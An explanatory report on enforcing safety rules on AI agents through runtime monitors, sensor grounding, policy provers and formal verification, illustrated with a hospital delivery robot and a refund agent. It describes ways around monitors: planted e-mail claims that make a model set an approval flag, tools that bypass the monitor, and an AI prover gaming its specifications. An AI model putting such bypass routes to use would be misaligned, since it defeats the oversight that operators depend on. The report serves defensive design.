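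Ammann now directs the programme, and Dalrymple advises it. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications and is spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects instead. These range from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices. First-round projects on physical applications will continue until their planned end. The team on one of these projects interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes the interviewees described.

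ARIA did not say it changed course because world models proved too hard to build, so the change doesn't vindicate the critics. But the programme's main demonstrations will now come from software, where the code describes precisely what the system does. Ammann still lists medical devices and robots that operate around people as later uses. The programme is due to end in late 2027, and she leaves open whether it will call for further applications before then.

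## Reading the state from sensors and tool outputs

Premise 4 of the deployment argument is that the system reads the predicates correctly. A monitor receives "true" or "false" for each predicate from other software, which computes these values from camera images, scanner signals or database replies. This step, called grounding, can go wrong even when the rule and the world model are both right.

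Suppose the delivery robot brings Anna's medicine to Ben's bed. Its rule, G (release → checked), is what the hospital wants, and its world model correctly allows for a scan that leaves `checked` false. But the scanner misreads Ben's creased wristband and reports a match, so `checked` becomes true and the monitor permits the release. Ben receives Anna's medicine, and neither the monitor nor an audit of the log finds a violation.

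A bed swap after a correct scan causes the same harm, but engineers can fill that gap by adding bed swaps to the world model. Adding scanner errors would do little good, because if any reported match could be false, the monitor would have to block every release. The hospital has to measure how often the scanner is wrong.

### From an error rate to wrong releases

Say a large hospital's robots make 100,000 deliveries a year and one in 200 arrives at the wrong patient. The identity check, wristband included, has a false-acceptance rate of 0.5%, which means that it accepts one wrong patient in 200. The expected number of wrong releases a year is

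100,000 × 1/200 × 0.005 = 2.5

The monitor's own count of violations stays at zero.

The multiplication assumes that the two errors are independent, meaning that whatever sends the robot to the wrong patient does not also make the check more likely to accept that patient. Suppose that in 50 of the 500 wrong visits, the patient is wearing the intended recipient's wristband because staff mixed up two bands at admission. The scanner accepts all 50, plus 0.5% of the other 450, so there are about 52 wrong releases a year instead of 2.5. A laboratory test with correctly labelled volunteers would still give a rate of 0.5%, because it would not include any swapped wristbands.

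The language model will probably propose another scan after one fails. If the errors are independent, three attempts raise the chance of accepting a wrong patient to 1 − 0.995³, or 1.5%, and the yearly total of such errors to about 7.5. If a crease in the band causes the error, further scans mostly repeat the first result, so the total rises less. The hospital should limit the number of attempts in either case.

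### Predicates from a simulator

Many experiments on constrained agents leave out grounding. Yang and colleagues read the predicates from the simulator, so their monitor's record of no violations in the household tasks does not test premise 4. Nukapotula and colleagues ran only the symbolic parts of their system in the planning benchmarks, but they used real sensors in their robot trials. RoboGuard takes the robot's map as given, so what Ravichandran and colleagues can claim for its formulas depends on the map's accuracy.

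*DKPROMPT* (2024) tests part of this step by using a vision-language model (VLM), a language model that also accepts images, to check predicates during household tasks. The VLM checks only visible predicates, such as `open` and `ontop`. The robot receives the true values of `inhand` and `hot` directly, and the software assumes that predicates it cannot perceive, such as `filled` and `turnedon`, are always true. This assumption lets a plan continue, but a monitor that assumed `checked` was always true could not enforce a rule that requires it.

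### How accurately vision-language models judge predicates

*ViPlan* (Merler, Dainese et al., 2025) provides the most detailed measurements. It tested 24 VLMs on stacking blocks and on simulated household tasks. The software turns each predicate into a question, such as "Is the agent holding a bowl?", which the VLM answers from the current image. A classical planner then uses the answers to plan. The five open models chosen for the full comparison solved 46% of the block tasks on average but only 5% of the household tasks. The stronger models judged "on" and "left of" almost perfectly in the block tasks, but GPT-5.2's accuracy in the household tasks varied greatly between predicates.

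| Predicate | Simple tasks | Medium tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| holding | 86% | 95% | 98% |
| on top of | 84% | 94% | 94% |
| inside | 67% | 94% | 88% |
| next to | 52% | 64% | 73% |
| open | 59% | 53% | 53% |
| reachable | 49% | 42% | 63% |

GPT-5.2 is no longer a frontier model, and newer ones probably score higher. Some of these errors also have little to do with the model. Whether an object is reachable depends on the length and joints of the robot's arm, which a photograph from the robot's own camera hardly shows. A program that uses the arm's geometry would determine reachability more reliably. Similarly, the delivery robot can use a weight sensor in the drawer, instead of a VLM, to detect whether it is loaded.

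Small error rates add up here as they do in a world model. One household task can need up to 120 of these judgements, and a single wrong one can ruin the plan. If errors were independent, a VLM with 99% accuracy would make all 120 judgements correctly 30% of the time, and one with 99.9% accuracy would do so 89% of the time.

The household set-up was also forgiving. The simulator supplied the values of predicates outside the camera's view and blocked any action whose preconditions did not hold, so when a VLM wrongly answered "yes", the robot only wasted an attempt. On a ward, where no simulator would block the action, the drawer would open.

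A monitor also needs a separate measure of false acceptances, because accuracy combines them with false rejections. In the hospital, 199 of 200 patients are the right ones, so a broken scanner that always reports a match is 99.5% accurate but accepts every wrong patient.

In *SYMBOLIZER* (Azirar, Ajanovic and Blum, 2026), the VLM produces a single list of the predicates it classifies as true. The software restricts this list to known predicates and to objects of the right type, which prevents invented names but not false statements. The list is scored by F1, the harmonic mean of the share of listed predicates that are true and the share of true predicates that are listed. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 1.000 on photographs of real blocks and 0.851 in a simulated kitchen, where the objects are smaller and harder to tell apart.

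Their results on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, in a 3D simulator, show how such scores relate to planning success. Gemini 3.1 Pro identified every object and goal correctly and scored 0.950 on predicates, and the planner solved 80% of the puzzles. With the cheaper Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which scored almost perfectly on objects and goals but 0.763 on predicates, the planner solved 48%.

Errors also cluster. *SkillWrapper* (2025) reports that a VLM judged predicates with 86.7% accuracy for a single robot arm and 98.5% for a two-armed robot. All the single arm's planning failures came from two predicates, `gripper_empty` and `holding`, which failed almost simultaneously because their meanings are closely related. A check that exactly one of the two is true would miss the error when both flip together.

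### Tool outputs

A software agent reads the state from databases and other tools instead of cameras. Some predicates are easy to read this way because the record determines the fact, as a bank's ledger determines an account balance. But if a refund depends on `parcel_returned`, the database entry is only someone's report about the parcel, and it can be wrong just as a scan can.

Records can also be out of date when the agent reads them. If the agent checks a payment method in a copy of the database that lags a minute behind, the check can return a method that has already changed. A change after the check is instead a gap in the world model. A program can handle both cases by checking the payment method and issuing the refund in one database transaction, which fails if the record has changed. This works only when the data and the action belong to the same system, so it doesn't work for a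 shop that relies on a bank's records, which the shop can't lock.

An agent can give the monitor a valid identifier for the wrong person. Suppose a rule allows a refund only if the customer owns the order, and the agent passes both the customer number and the order number to the monitor. The monitor correctly finds that customer 4417 owns the order, but the person in the chat is customer 2093. The agent may have copied the number from the conversation or made it up. Nothing in the database would reveal the mistake, so the monitor should take the customer number from the login session, which the language model can't alter.

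Text in tool outputs is the hardest source to use safely, because anyone who can write to it can influence what the agent reads. A monitor still blocks a forbidden refund if an attacker plants an instruction to issue it, but a planted false claim is more dangerous. If a language model sets `approved` to true because an e-mail says "the supervisor has approved this refund", the monitor allows the refund even though no supervisor approved it. An old approval for another order would have the same effect, even with no attacker involved. The remedy is to compute `approved` from a record that only supervisors can write to, and to treat everything in the e-mail as unverified.

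### True, false and unknown

Software that must answer "true" or "false" has to guess when it lacks evidence. Many planners treat any fact that has not been confirmed as false. This is cautious for G (release → checked), because the drawer stays shut when the check is unconfirmed, but dangerous for G ¬(release ∧ moving), because a robot with a broken speed sensor would count as standing still.

A third value, "unknown", removes the need for a single default across all rules. The monitor tries both values of an unknown predicate and permits an action only if the automaton ends in a live state either way. It then keeps track of every state the automaton might be in. With the original rule, ¬release W checked, a doubtful scan leaves both "waiting" and "cleared" possible, so the monitor blocks the release until a clear scan removes the doubt.

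A planner can also use the third value to decide when to look more closely. *Seeing is Believing* (Zhao, McClinton and colleagues, 2025) replaces each predicate with two: "known to be true" and "known to be false". If neither holds, the planner can add an observation to the plan, such as opening a drawer or looking into a cup from above. When the robot had to clear a drawer whose contents it couldn't see at first, this system succeeded in 8 of 10 runs, while the best of the other methods succeeded in 1.

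Zhao and colleagues, however, assume that every observation is correct and that knowledge never expires. Neither assumption holds for an identity check. The scanner that misread Ben's band reported a match instead of "unknown", and even a correct match has to expire because of bed swaps.

*Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding* (Azran, Navat and Keren, 2026) uses the VLM's own probabilities instead. For each predicate, the VLM is asked to answer "true", "false" or "null", where "null" means too little evidence. If "null" is the most likely answer, the predicate gets probability 0.5. Otherwise, it gets the probability of "true" divided by the combined probability of "true" and "false". The software combines these values into probabilities for whole states and collects the most likely states until their total probability reaches a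 threshold θ. The planner then looks for a plan that works from every state in this set.

Azran and colleagues tested this with GPT-4.1 on the *ViPlan* household tasks, after removing the simulator's information about hidden objects. In one task, the robot couldn't see a bowl inside a closed cabinet. The probabilistic system opened the cabinet first, a plan that works whether or not the bowl is inside.

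| Household tasks completed | Only true or false | With probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| simple | 40.0% | 86.7% |
| medium | 21.4% | 57.1% |
| hard | 0% | 66.7% |

They also prove that the real state is in the collection if the errors in the predicates' probabilities add up to less than θ. At θ = 0.95, the average error can be almost 0.24 with four predicates but must be below 0.01 with 100, so a larger vocabulary requires a more accurate VLM.

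To calculate probabilities for whole states, the software treats predicates as independent except where it can derive dependencies from the planning model, which Azran and colleagues call an approximation. Repeated images raise a related problem. In another of their tasks, a radio stood behind the empty gripper and the VLM wrongly classified the robot as holding a book. If the VLM gave that classification a probability of 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1, in each of three similar images, the software would multiply the odds to get 64 to 1, a probability of 98.5%. Azran and colleagues' proof that repeated looking eventually helps doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that the VLM favours the right answer whenever the predicate is visible. The robot would have to look from a different angle.

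### Conformal prediction

A VLM's stated confidence of 95% doesn't mean that it is right 95% of the time. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns such scores into a guarantee. *Explore until Confident* (2024) applies it to a VLM that answers questions about images. For an identity check that gives a confidence for "match" and for "no match", it works as follows:

1. Staff collect N scans and establish the right answer for each in some other way.
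2. For each scan, the score is 1 minus the confidence that the check gave to the right answer. A high score means a bad mistake.
3. For an allowed error rate α, take the k-th smallest score, where k is (N + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. Call this score q.
4. For a new scan, keep every answer whose confidence is at least 1 − q.

The monitor sets `checked` to true only if "match" is the sole answer left. The answers kept include the right one with probability at least 1 − α. This guarantee holds however the VLM works, provided the old and new scans are exchangeable, meaning that every order of arrival is equally likely. Scans drawn independently from one fixed population are exchangeable. Exchangeability makes the new scan's score equally likely to take any of the N + 1 places in the ranking, so it is among the k smallest with probability at least k/(N + 1), which is at least 1 − α.

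The method can exclude an answer only if the number of labelled scans, N, is at least 1/α − 1, where α is the error rate. An error rate of 0.5% therefore requires at least 199 labelled scans, and an error rate of one in a million requires at least 999,999.

The guarantee is also an average over all scans. Only one patient in 200 is the wrong one, so a check that misses every wrong patient can still satisfy a 99.5% guarantee. The hospital should calibrate on wrong patients alone, but it has few real cases, and volunteers who play the wrong patient may not resemble real ones.

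*Safe Planning in Unknown Environments Using Conformalized Semantic Maps* (Sundarsingh, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the method can help a robot. A simulated vehicle had to keep 4 metres from people but only half a metre from trees, and its vision software often labelled a person standing among trees as a tree. Conformal prediction produced a set of possible labels for each square of the map, and the planner used the one that required the greatest distance. The researchers scored each of 50 calibration environments by the worst error anywhere on the map during any of ten sample routes. The guarantee therefore covers a whole journey instead of a single reading, though strictly the calibration would have to cover every possible route.

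| Planner, 61 test environments | Right label always in the set | Journeys completed safely | Average route |
|---|---|---|---|
| likeliest label only | 10.2% | 65.6% | 48.9 m |
| vision software's own probabilities, 90% target | 41.7% | 76.7% | 66.1 m |
| conformal prediction, 90% target | 90.2% | 96.7% | 71.7 m |

They then changed the number and position of the trees and simulated dawn and dusk instead of midday. The share of journeys in which the sets always contained the right label fell from 90.2% to 80.3%, below the target, because the new environments were no longer exchangeable with the old ones. The share of safe journeys fell only to 93.4%, since a wrong label doesn't always lead the robot too close to something.

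A hospital takes the same risk if it calibrates its scanner by day and uses it at night, or if it changes its wristband supplier. So does anyone facing an attacker, who can choose the input most likely to deceive the system. Sundarsingh and colleagues also exclude sensor failures. If the sensor returns nothing from a person within range, the map shows free space where the person is, and calibrating the labels cannot correct that.

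### Perception contracts and independent sensors

A perception contract lets engineers separate the proof about the controller from the evidence about the sensor. It states the conditions under which the sensor's reading is reliable and the maximum error under those conditions. For example, a distance sensor's contract may specify an error of at most 5 centimetres in indoor light. If the robot must stay at least 50 centimetres from people, the monitor enforces a measured distance of at least 55, and the proof covers every reading that the contract allows. Testers then only have to check the sensor against its contract, without running the whole robot. When the conditions don't hold, for instance in direct sunlight, the monitor treats the distance as unknown.

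A contract for the scanner could state that the scanner reports a match only if the barcode it read carries the order's patient number. Wording this precise makes it clear that the contract does not cover who is wearing the wristband, so the hospital has to check that through its admission procedure or in some other way.

Suppose the robot also asks patients for their date of birth, and this check also accepts one wrong patient in 200. If the two checks fail independently, both accept the same wrong patient with probability 0.005², and the 2.5 wrong releases a year fall to 0.0125, or one every 80 years. But if one in ten of the scanner's false acceptances has a cause that also defeats the other check, the robot still makes about one wrong release every four years. An error in the patient database could be such a cause, because both checks compare their readings with it. Asking the same VLM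 about the same image twice gives even less protection.

A second check also turns away more of the right patients. If each check alone refuses 2% of them, the two together refuse almost 4%, so the robot needs help to complete about 3,900 deliveries a year.

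## Proving the enforcement software correct, and what that costs

Premise 5 of the deployment argument is that the enforcement software is correct and intercepts every action. A monitor's guarantee applies to a mathematical function, but a hospital installs a program, which can differ from that function. Suppose the delivery robot's monitor keeps its table in a file and, when it can't read the file, logs a warning and passes the command on. If the disk fails, the drawer opens for anyone, even though the formula, the world model and the scanner are all correct.

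A proof about the program itself would rule this out. Such proofs used to take years of expert work, so few projects attempted them. In 2026 language models made the proofs much less work to write, but the other work a proof requires has not fallen as much.

### The trusted base

The trusted base is all the code that must be right for the guarantee to hold. For the robot, it includes the monitor, the program that turned the formulas into an automaton, the compiler, the operating system and the drawer lock's software. An error in any of them can open the drawer. The language model is not in the trusted base, because the monitor checks whatever the model proposes.

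In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) make this exclusion exact by treating the AI as a source that may emit any value of the permitted action types. They use the verification language Dafny to prove that the surrounding framework enforces its policy for every such value. For the robot, such a proof would cover even a command to open drawer 7 of a four-drawer cabinet. The proof would not depend on the model's training, so the hospital could replace the model without a new proof. The method applies only to properties that engineers can state in terms of the framework's state and the actions that cross its boundary. They could use it to prove that the lock receives an open command only after a successful check, but not that the robot answers patients' questions accurately.

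A proof removes some code from the trusted base but adds other things to it. Once engineers have verified the monitor, the hospital no longer has to trust the monitor's code, but it does have to trust the program that checked the proof and the formal description of how the processor executes instructions. This is worthwhile if these are smaller or better tested than the code they replace. The Ethereum Foundation says verification promises to shrink the trusted base to a short list of components that experts can examine closely.

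Bugs can remain in whatever a proof doesn't cover. The developers of lean-zip, a compression library written in Lean, proved theorems about its compression and decompression. A tester then attacked it with Claude and a fuzzer, a program that feeds software vast numbers of altered inputs. According to an excerpt on jmason.ie (2026), 105 million runs produced no memory errors in the library's own code. The tester did find two bugs, both outside the proofs. One was in the module that reads the headers of zip files, about which nothing had been proved, according to the original account on kirancodes.me. The module reserved as much memory as the header specified, so a forged header could crash the program. The other was a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that Lean programs depend on. A verified monitor could fail in the same way if an unverified module reads the scanner's messages.

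### Complete mediation

Complete mediation means that the monitor checks every action. In 1975, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder listed it among their design principles for secure computers. A proof about the monitor's code doesn't establish complete mediation, because the proof covers only the commands that reach the monitor. On the robot, a maintenance command might bypass the monitor, and so might a command from the language model if the model also has a tool for running programs on a computer that controls the lock.

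Engineers could close such routes one at a time, but they might miss one. It is safer to move the check to a point that no command can avoid. For example, the lock could accept only commands that carry a cryptographic signature, and only the monitor would hold the signing key. The engineers would then have to show that no other program can read that key and that the lock always verifies the signature. A nurse's mechanical key would still open the drawer, so the hospital would need a separate rule for mechanical keys.

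Software agents can write new programs while they work, which makes a list of routes even less reliable. OpenShell, an open-source system from NVIDIA (2026) for running agents, therefore treats everything the agent does as untrusted. A sandbox restricts the files and processes the agent can reach. A supervisor outside the sandbox checks outbound requests against a policy and controls access to passwords and keys. According to Red Hat, the sandbox uses three Linux features: Landlock restricts access to files, seccomp restricts which services a program may request from the operating system, and network namespaces isolate its network connections. Programs the agent writes inside the sandbox run under the same restrictions. This design also puts two more components in the trusted base: the core of Linux, which is far larger than any monitor, and Open Policy Agent, the software that evaluates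 the network rules.

Even complete mediation at one boundary does not cover what happens beyond it. In April 2026, KelpDAO, a cryptocurrency service, lost $292 million through its bridge, which moves assets between blockchains. According to Runtime Verification, a company that sells formal verification, every audited component on the blockchain behaved as specified. The attack took place in the ordinary computer systems around those components.

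### How a solver compares two policies

Agents that work for hours often request further permissions, and someone has to decide whether each new policy is still acceptable. Watson (2026), in *What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents*, uses an SMT solver for this problem. Given two policies, the solver searches for a request that the first allows and the second forbids. If it proves that none exists, the first policy is no more permissive than the second.

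Suppose a company sets a ceiling for its refund agent, meaning a policy that no other policy may exceed. An AI system then proposes a shorter policy:

```
ceiling:  amount <= 100 and (owner or supervisor)
proposed: amount <= 100 and owner or supervisor
search:   proposed and not ceiling
```

Here `owner` means that the customer owns the order, and `supervisor` means that a supervisor has approved the refund. "And" binds more tightly than "or", so the computer reads the proposed policy as (amount <= 100 and owner) or supervisor. There are two ways to satisfy it:

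1. The amount is at most 100 and the customer owns the order. The ceiling allows this too, so the search fails here.
2. A supervisor has approved the refund. The part of the ceiling in brackets is then true, so the ceiling can forbid the refund only if the amount exceeds 100. Nothing in the proposed policy prevents that.

The solver returns a counterexample such as amount = 101, owner = false, supervisor = true. To find it, one part of the solver assigns true or false to each condition, and another checks whether some number fits the resulting inequalities. If the developer restores the brackets, both cases fail and the solver reports that no counterexample exists. This result covers every possible amount, whereas testing the proposed policy only with refunds of 20, 50 and 100 would have shown no difference.

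To show that two policies are equivalent, the solver must also search in the other direction. In the example, the ceiling allows nothing that the proposed policy forbids, so the proposed policy is strictly more permissive.

### Policy provers in use

Google's *Securing the agentic era* introduced a policy prover in August 2026 for the Common Expression Language (CEL), a small language for writing conditions, such as which programs may start on a server cluster. The prover uses Z3, an SMT solver. In one of Google's examples, which contains the same bracket mistake, a rule allows network ports 80 and 443 in production. An agent rewrites the rule without the brackets, and the prover finds that the new version also allows port 443 outside production.

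Developers can also state an invariant, a property that should hold for every request. In another example, the invariant is that nobody may start a privileged program in production without approval or administrator status. The policy's first line allows this without either, so the later lines that require approval are never applied. The prover returns a request that exploits this mistake. If a possible violation depends on a custom function for which the prover has no mathematical description, it returns "Inconclusive" instead of reporting a violation. A company that lets agents change policies should therefore treat "Inconclusive" as a refusal. For nested data, such as lists inside lists, the prover searches only to a depth that the developer sets.

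NVIDIA's prover for OpenShell checks whether a policy stays within a ceiling set by the organisation. Raman (2026), in *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell*, explains why NVIDIA is moving its sandbox policies to Cedar, an open policy language that began at Amazon. A main reason is that comparing two Cedar policies is decidable, meaning that an algorithm exists that always finishes with the right answer. No such algorithm can exist for programs in an unrestricted language. Cedar also offers a route to temporal policies, but in November 2026 Raman listed both these and the prover as future work on the Cedar version.

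Temporal policies matter because an ordinary permission policy is applied to each request separately. It can express G (release → checked) if other software supplies the current value of `checked`. But ¬release W checked depends on whether a check has ever succeeded, so some software has to record that. A prover that compares policies also covers only the policy text. The agent can exceed its permissions despite a correct proof if the supervisor misinterprets the policy or a request reaches the network without passing through the supervisor.

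### AgentProof and VeriGuard

Two of the systems that Dantas and colleagues searched for by name do part of their checking before the agent runs. One of them, AgentProof, checks the graph of a workflow. Each node is a step, such as "look up order", "ask a supervisor" or "issue refund", and each arrow leads to a possible next step. To check that no refund happens without a supervisor, a program can delete the supervisor's node and test whether any path still leads from the start to the refund. This takes one pass through the graph, so it is fast. AgentProof's developers applied it to 18 workflows, and its checks take under a second for graphs of up to 5,000 nodes.

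The check assumes that the agent can act only by following the arrows. If the step "look up order" gives the language model a general database tool, the model could use it to issue a refund without reaching the refund node. AgentProof suits companies that fix the workflow in advance and give each step only the tools it needs.

In VeriGuard, a language model turns a safety requirement written in ordinary language into policy code and a formal contract for that code. A verifier then checks that the code meets the contract. At run time, the verified code checks each action before the agent carries it out. Most of the demanding work happens once, in advance. Verification removes the policy code from the trusted base but not the contract, which a language model wrote and which may misstate the requirement.

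### From person-years to weeks

Verification effort is usually compared with that for seL4, a microkernel of about 8,700 lines of C. A microkernel is the small core of an operating system that controls access to memory and devices. seL4's developers proved functional correctness, meaning that the code does exactly what its specification describes for every input. This took 20 person-years, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), or about 435 lines per person-year and two lines per working day.

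In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem published proofs about the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. They started from existing fuzz tests, which are short programs that pass arbitrary input to a library and should finish without crashing. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Anthropic turned this expectation into a theorem that, for every input under 64 megabytes, the program ends normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing could not cover them all. Claude wrote each proof, and the small central program of the proof assistant Rocq checked it. The work took a few weeks.

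Google DeepMind followed in November 2026 with Signal, the messaging service. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) reports that DeepMind's AI agents wrote over three million lines of Lean and verified the core cryptographic protections down to the machine instructions. Nobody had verified the implementation of a widely used cryptographic protocol before, by any method. The agents found no new flaws in the parts they covered. *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* (VPNLab.io, 2026) lists what the proof leaves out, including group chats, the phone apps, key generation, and side channels, such as the time an operation takes, from which an attacker might infer a secret. *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (EconoTimes, 2026) points out that the proof covers a small test program built around Signal's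 library, not the whole library.

| | seL4 | 123 libraries | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property proved | the code does exactly what the specification describes | the test program ends normally | the main security properties of one-to-one messaging |
| Code covered | about 8,700 lines of C | 239 compiled test programs for RISC-V processors | a compiled test program |
| Some of the limits | the original proof assumed a correct compiler, start-up code and hardware | one thread, inputs under 64 MB, fixed memory, a model of Linux | no group chats, phone apps, side channels or key generation |
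| Effort | 20 person-years | a few weeks | over three million lines of proof, all by AI |

The effort behind these proofs can't be compared directly because the properties differ too much. Functional correctness specifies every result that seL4 produces. The no-crash theorem rules out only crashes and failed assertions, so a library that satisfies it may still return wrong results, and a monitor that approved every request could satisfy it too. Claude also patched some libraries before it could prove anything about them, so those proofs apply to the repaired code, which users may not have installed. Anthropic is publishing specifications for programs it could not prove as well, so it attempted more than the 123 libraries.

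Proofs nevertheless take less human effort than they used to. Theorem's *lf-lean* covers a single task, in which AI translated 1,276 items from Rocq into Lean and proved the translations correct. Theorem estimates that people would have needed three person-months for the translation and another 2.5 person-years for the proofs.

Counts of proof lines are a poor guide to any of this. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) gives that figure for the 123 libraries, while *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) mentions a billion. For Signal, EconoTimes reports about 6.5 million generated lines, but DeepMind reports three million. Nobody will read every line, but that isn't necessary because a small program checks each step.

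A monitor for an agent is much smaller than seL4, so an ordinary company should now be able to prove one correct. The software around the monitor is larger, but AI can already find errors there. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had Claude Opus 5.5 write formal models of the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) report that a couple of short prompts produced 16 sets of corrections to the code. They welcome the result but add that it shows how well the method finds bugs, not that the toolkit is correct.

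### What remains expensive

Anthropic and Theorem avoided most of the work of writing specifications. Every fuzz test already implied the property "does not crash", and in *lf-lean* the original text determined what counted as a correct translation, so a program could generate all 1,276 specifications. A hospital's monitor has no existing standard like these from which to derive its specifications.

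Tolmach and Klaus list the decisions that come before a proof about a much simpler component, a queue that several programs use at once. Someone has to decide whether the queue must preserve the order of its items, whether a request for memory can fail, and which operations must run without interruption. The robot's specification requires similar decisions, such as whether one scan is enough for two release commands that arrive at the same moment. An AI system rewarded for finished proofs has an incentive to choose the weaker requirement, and the proof won't show that it did.

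The proof also needs a mathematical model of the program. If a language model writes it from the monitor's code, it may leave out what the code does when a file is missing. The proof could then succeed even though the real monitor opens the drawer when the disk fails. Tolmach and Klaus prefer a translation program with fixed rules, because an engineer who finds an error in a rule can correct it for all programs. An easier safeguard is to run the model and the real program on the same random inputs and compare the results, which exposes some differences but can't prove that there are none. Anthropic and DeepMind reduced the problem by working on the compiled code, so they needed a model of the processor but didn't have to trust the compiler.

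Making proofs easier to produce doesn't reduce the work of review. Suppose the hospital has 60 rules, and a pharmacist and an engineer each spend two hours on every rule. That takes 240 hours in total, or three working weeks each, even if the AI finishes the proofs overnight. They also have to review the definitions behind the theorem, such as what counts as an open drawer.

A change to the code can invalidate the proof, and software changes constantly, but this is less of a problem than it used to be. Microsoft is rewriting SymCrypt, its main cryptographic library, in the programming language Rust, and its engineers keep adding optimisations for particular processors. A translation program turns the Rust code into Lean, and a presentation by Lean (2026) describes how the proofs adapt to each rewrite. Son Ho, who works on the project, says the team is verifying code faster than it can write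 it.

Faster proofs help most when the requirement stays the same. If the hospital adds a second robot, staff have to decide which rules apply when both robots are at the same bed, and then review the new specification. After an update to the trusted base, such as a new version of the operating system, the monitor's proof is still logically valid, but someone has to confirm that the system still behaves as the proof assumes. For proofs about compiled code, even a new compiler version can require a new proof of an unchanged program, because it may produce different instructions.

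### State explosion

Proofs about the monitor's code require computation, and so do checks of the world model. Each added predicate doubles the model's number of possible states, a growth engineers call state explosion. If the delivery robot's model goes from four predicates for one patient to five for each of six patients, it has 30 predicates and about a billion possible states.

| Predicates | States | Time at a million states per second |
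|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | less than a second |
| 30 | about 1.07 billion | 18 minutes |
| 40 | about 1.1 trillion | 13 days |
| 50 | about 1.1 quadrillion | 36 years |

Adding robots also multiplies the number of states. Ten robots with 16 states each have 16¹⁰ joint states, about 1.1 trillion. AgentProof avoids most of this growth because its graphs contain only the steps of a workflow. If a graph of 5,000 nodes also had to record whether each of ten predicates was true, it could have more than five million states.

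Many of the states never occur, since the robot can't be at six bedsides at once, and engineers can avoid visiting the rest one by one. They can split the model by patient, as with the monitor's automata. Six models with five predicates each have 192 states in total, but the split doesn't work if patients swap beds or share a drawer. Engineers can also describe whole sets of states with a formula. For example, "`checked` is false" covers half of the billion states, and a solver can work with the formula directly.

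A third way is to use a solver to test whether the states that satisfy the rule can serve as the covered states of a safety proof. No permitted action may lead out of the covered states, so the solver searches for one that does, without listing the states. The first attempt often fails because the action it finds can start from a state the robot could never reach. An engineer or an AI system then has to add a condition that excludes such states, for example that at most one drawer is open. In the worst case the solver still needs exponential time, and it may stop without an answer.

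### What the check costs during a run

Runtime overhead is the extra time and computing power that enforcement uses while the agent works. Most studies of constrained LLM agents count violations and completed tasks but don't measure this overhead. Wang, Poskitt and Sun do, and they report that AgentSpec adds milliseconds. A language model often takes seconds to choose an action, so the added delay hardly matters for a refund agent.

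The decision is usually the fastest part of enforcement. Looking up the next state of an automaton takes less than a millionth of a second, but reading the predicates can take far longer. If a database query takes 20 milliseconds and a question to a vision-language model takes two seconds, then over 40 actions with one reading each, the database adds 0.8 seconds and the vision-language model adds 80. Solver time is harder to predict because it varies with the formula. Agent-C blocks a call when its solver runs out of time, so a slow solver makes the agent less useful but not less safe.

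For a machine that moves, a late answer can itself be dangerous. At 1 metre per second, the delivery robot travels 10 centimetres during a 0.1-second check, and the world model has to allow for that distance. It must allow for the slowest check rather than the average one, because even rare delays will recur. With five actions per delivery and 73,000 deliveries a year, a delay that affects one check in 10,000 occurs about 36 times a year. The hospital therefore needs to know the longest check time, which a study that reports only the average does not provide.

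### What "formally verified" hides

Keles objects to the phrase "formally verified software" and wants people to state which properties they have verified of which program. A bug report is easy to check, because anyone can repeat the steps and watch the program fail. A claim of verification is much stronger because it covers every possible input, and one mistake in the definitions or the trusted base can invalidate it. Years of peer review gave work such as seL4 some protection against such mistakes. Keles guesses that AI has multiplied the amount of "formally verified" software by perhaps a thousand, far more than reviewers can examine.

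A recent case supports the objection. Succinct's SP1 Hypercube software produces cryptographic evidence that another program ran correctly. Verification had established strong security properties for certain parts of it. The Ethereum Foundation describes the known limits of that work and further gaps discovered later. It recommends that people who work on the security of such systems change how they communicate about verification.

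The objection applies more to the label than to the proofs. In lean-zip, the verified part withstood 105 million attempts to break it, and an earlier study of the verified C compiler CompCert found bugs in its unverified front end but none in its verified optimisation steps. Keles, who is optimistic about verification, also credits Anthropic and DeepMind with stating the limits of their proofs and what the proofs assume. The danger is greater when a buyer sees such a result only as a single word in a brochure.

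A hospital can ask its supplier to state the theorem and its assumptions in plain words. For the delivery robot, an accurate statement might be: "Whatever command the language model issues, the monitor signs an open command only if it has recorded a successful check, provided that the processor, the operating system and the proof checker work as described." A nurse who reads this can see that it doesn't cover the mechanical key or a wristband on the wrong patient.

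## What happens after an action is blocked

Premise 6 of the deployment argument is that a blocked action leaves the system in a safe state. This can fail because events continue after the monitor blocks an action. If it stops the delivery robot in a doorway, an emergency team can't get a bed through. If an airline's agent has cancelled a passenger's flight and the monitor then blocks the replacement booking, the passenger has no flight. In both cases the trace may satisfy every constraint. Refusing to act can even cause an accident. *From Refusal to Recovery*, by Pandya, Bland and colleagues, gives the example of an agent that refuses to steer a car away from an obstacle.

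### Fallback states

A fallback state is a state in which the system can stop or wait without causing harm. For the delivery robot, this could mean standing in a marked bay beside the corridor with its drawers shut. Premise 6 requires that the robot can reach such a state from every state the monitor permits, whatever the environment does. A program can check this in the world model by working backwards:

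1. Mark all fallback states.
2. Mark every other state that has an action which breaks no constraint and whose possible outcomes are all marked already.
3. Repeat step 2 until nothing changes.

During the run, the monitor permits an action only if all its possible outcomes are marked. If the monitor blocks the next action, the robot can still reach a bay safely.

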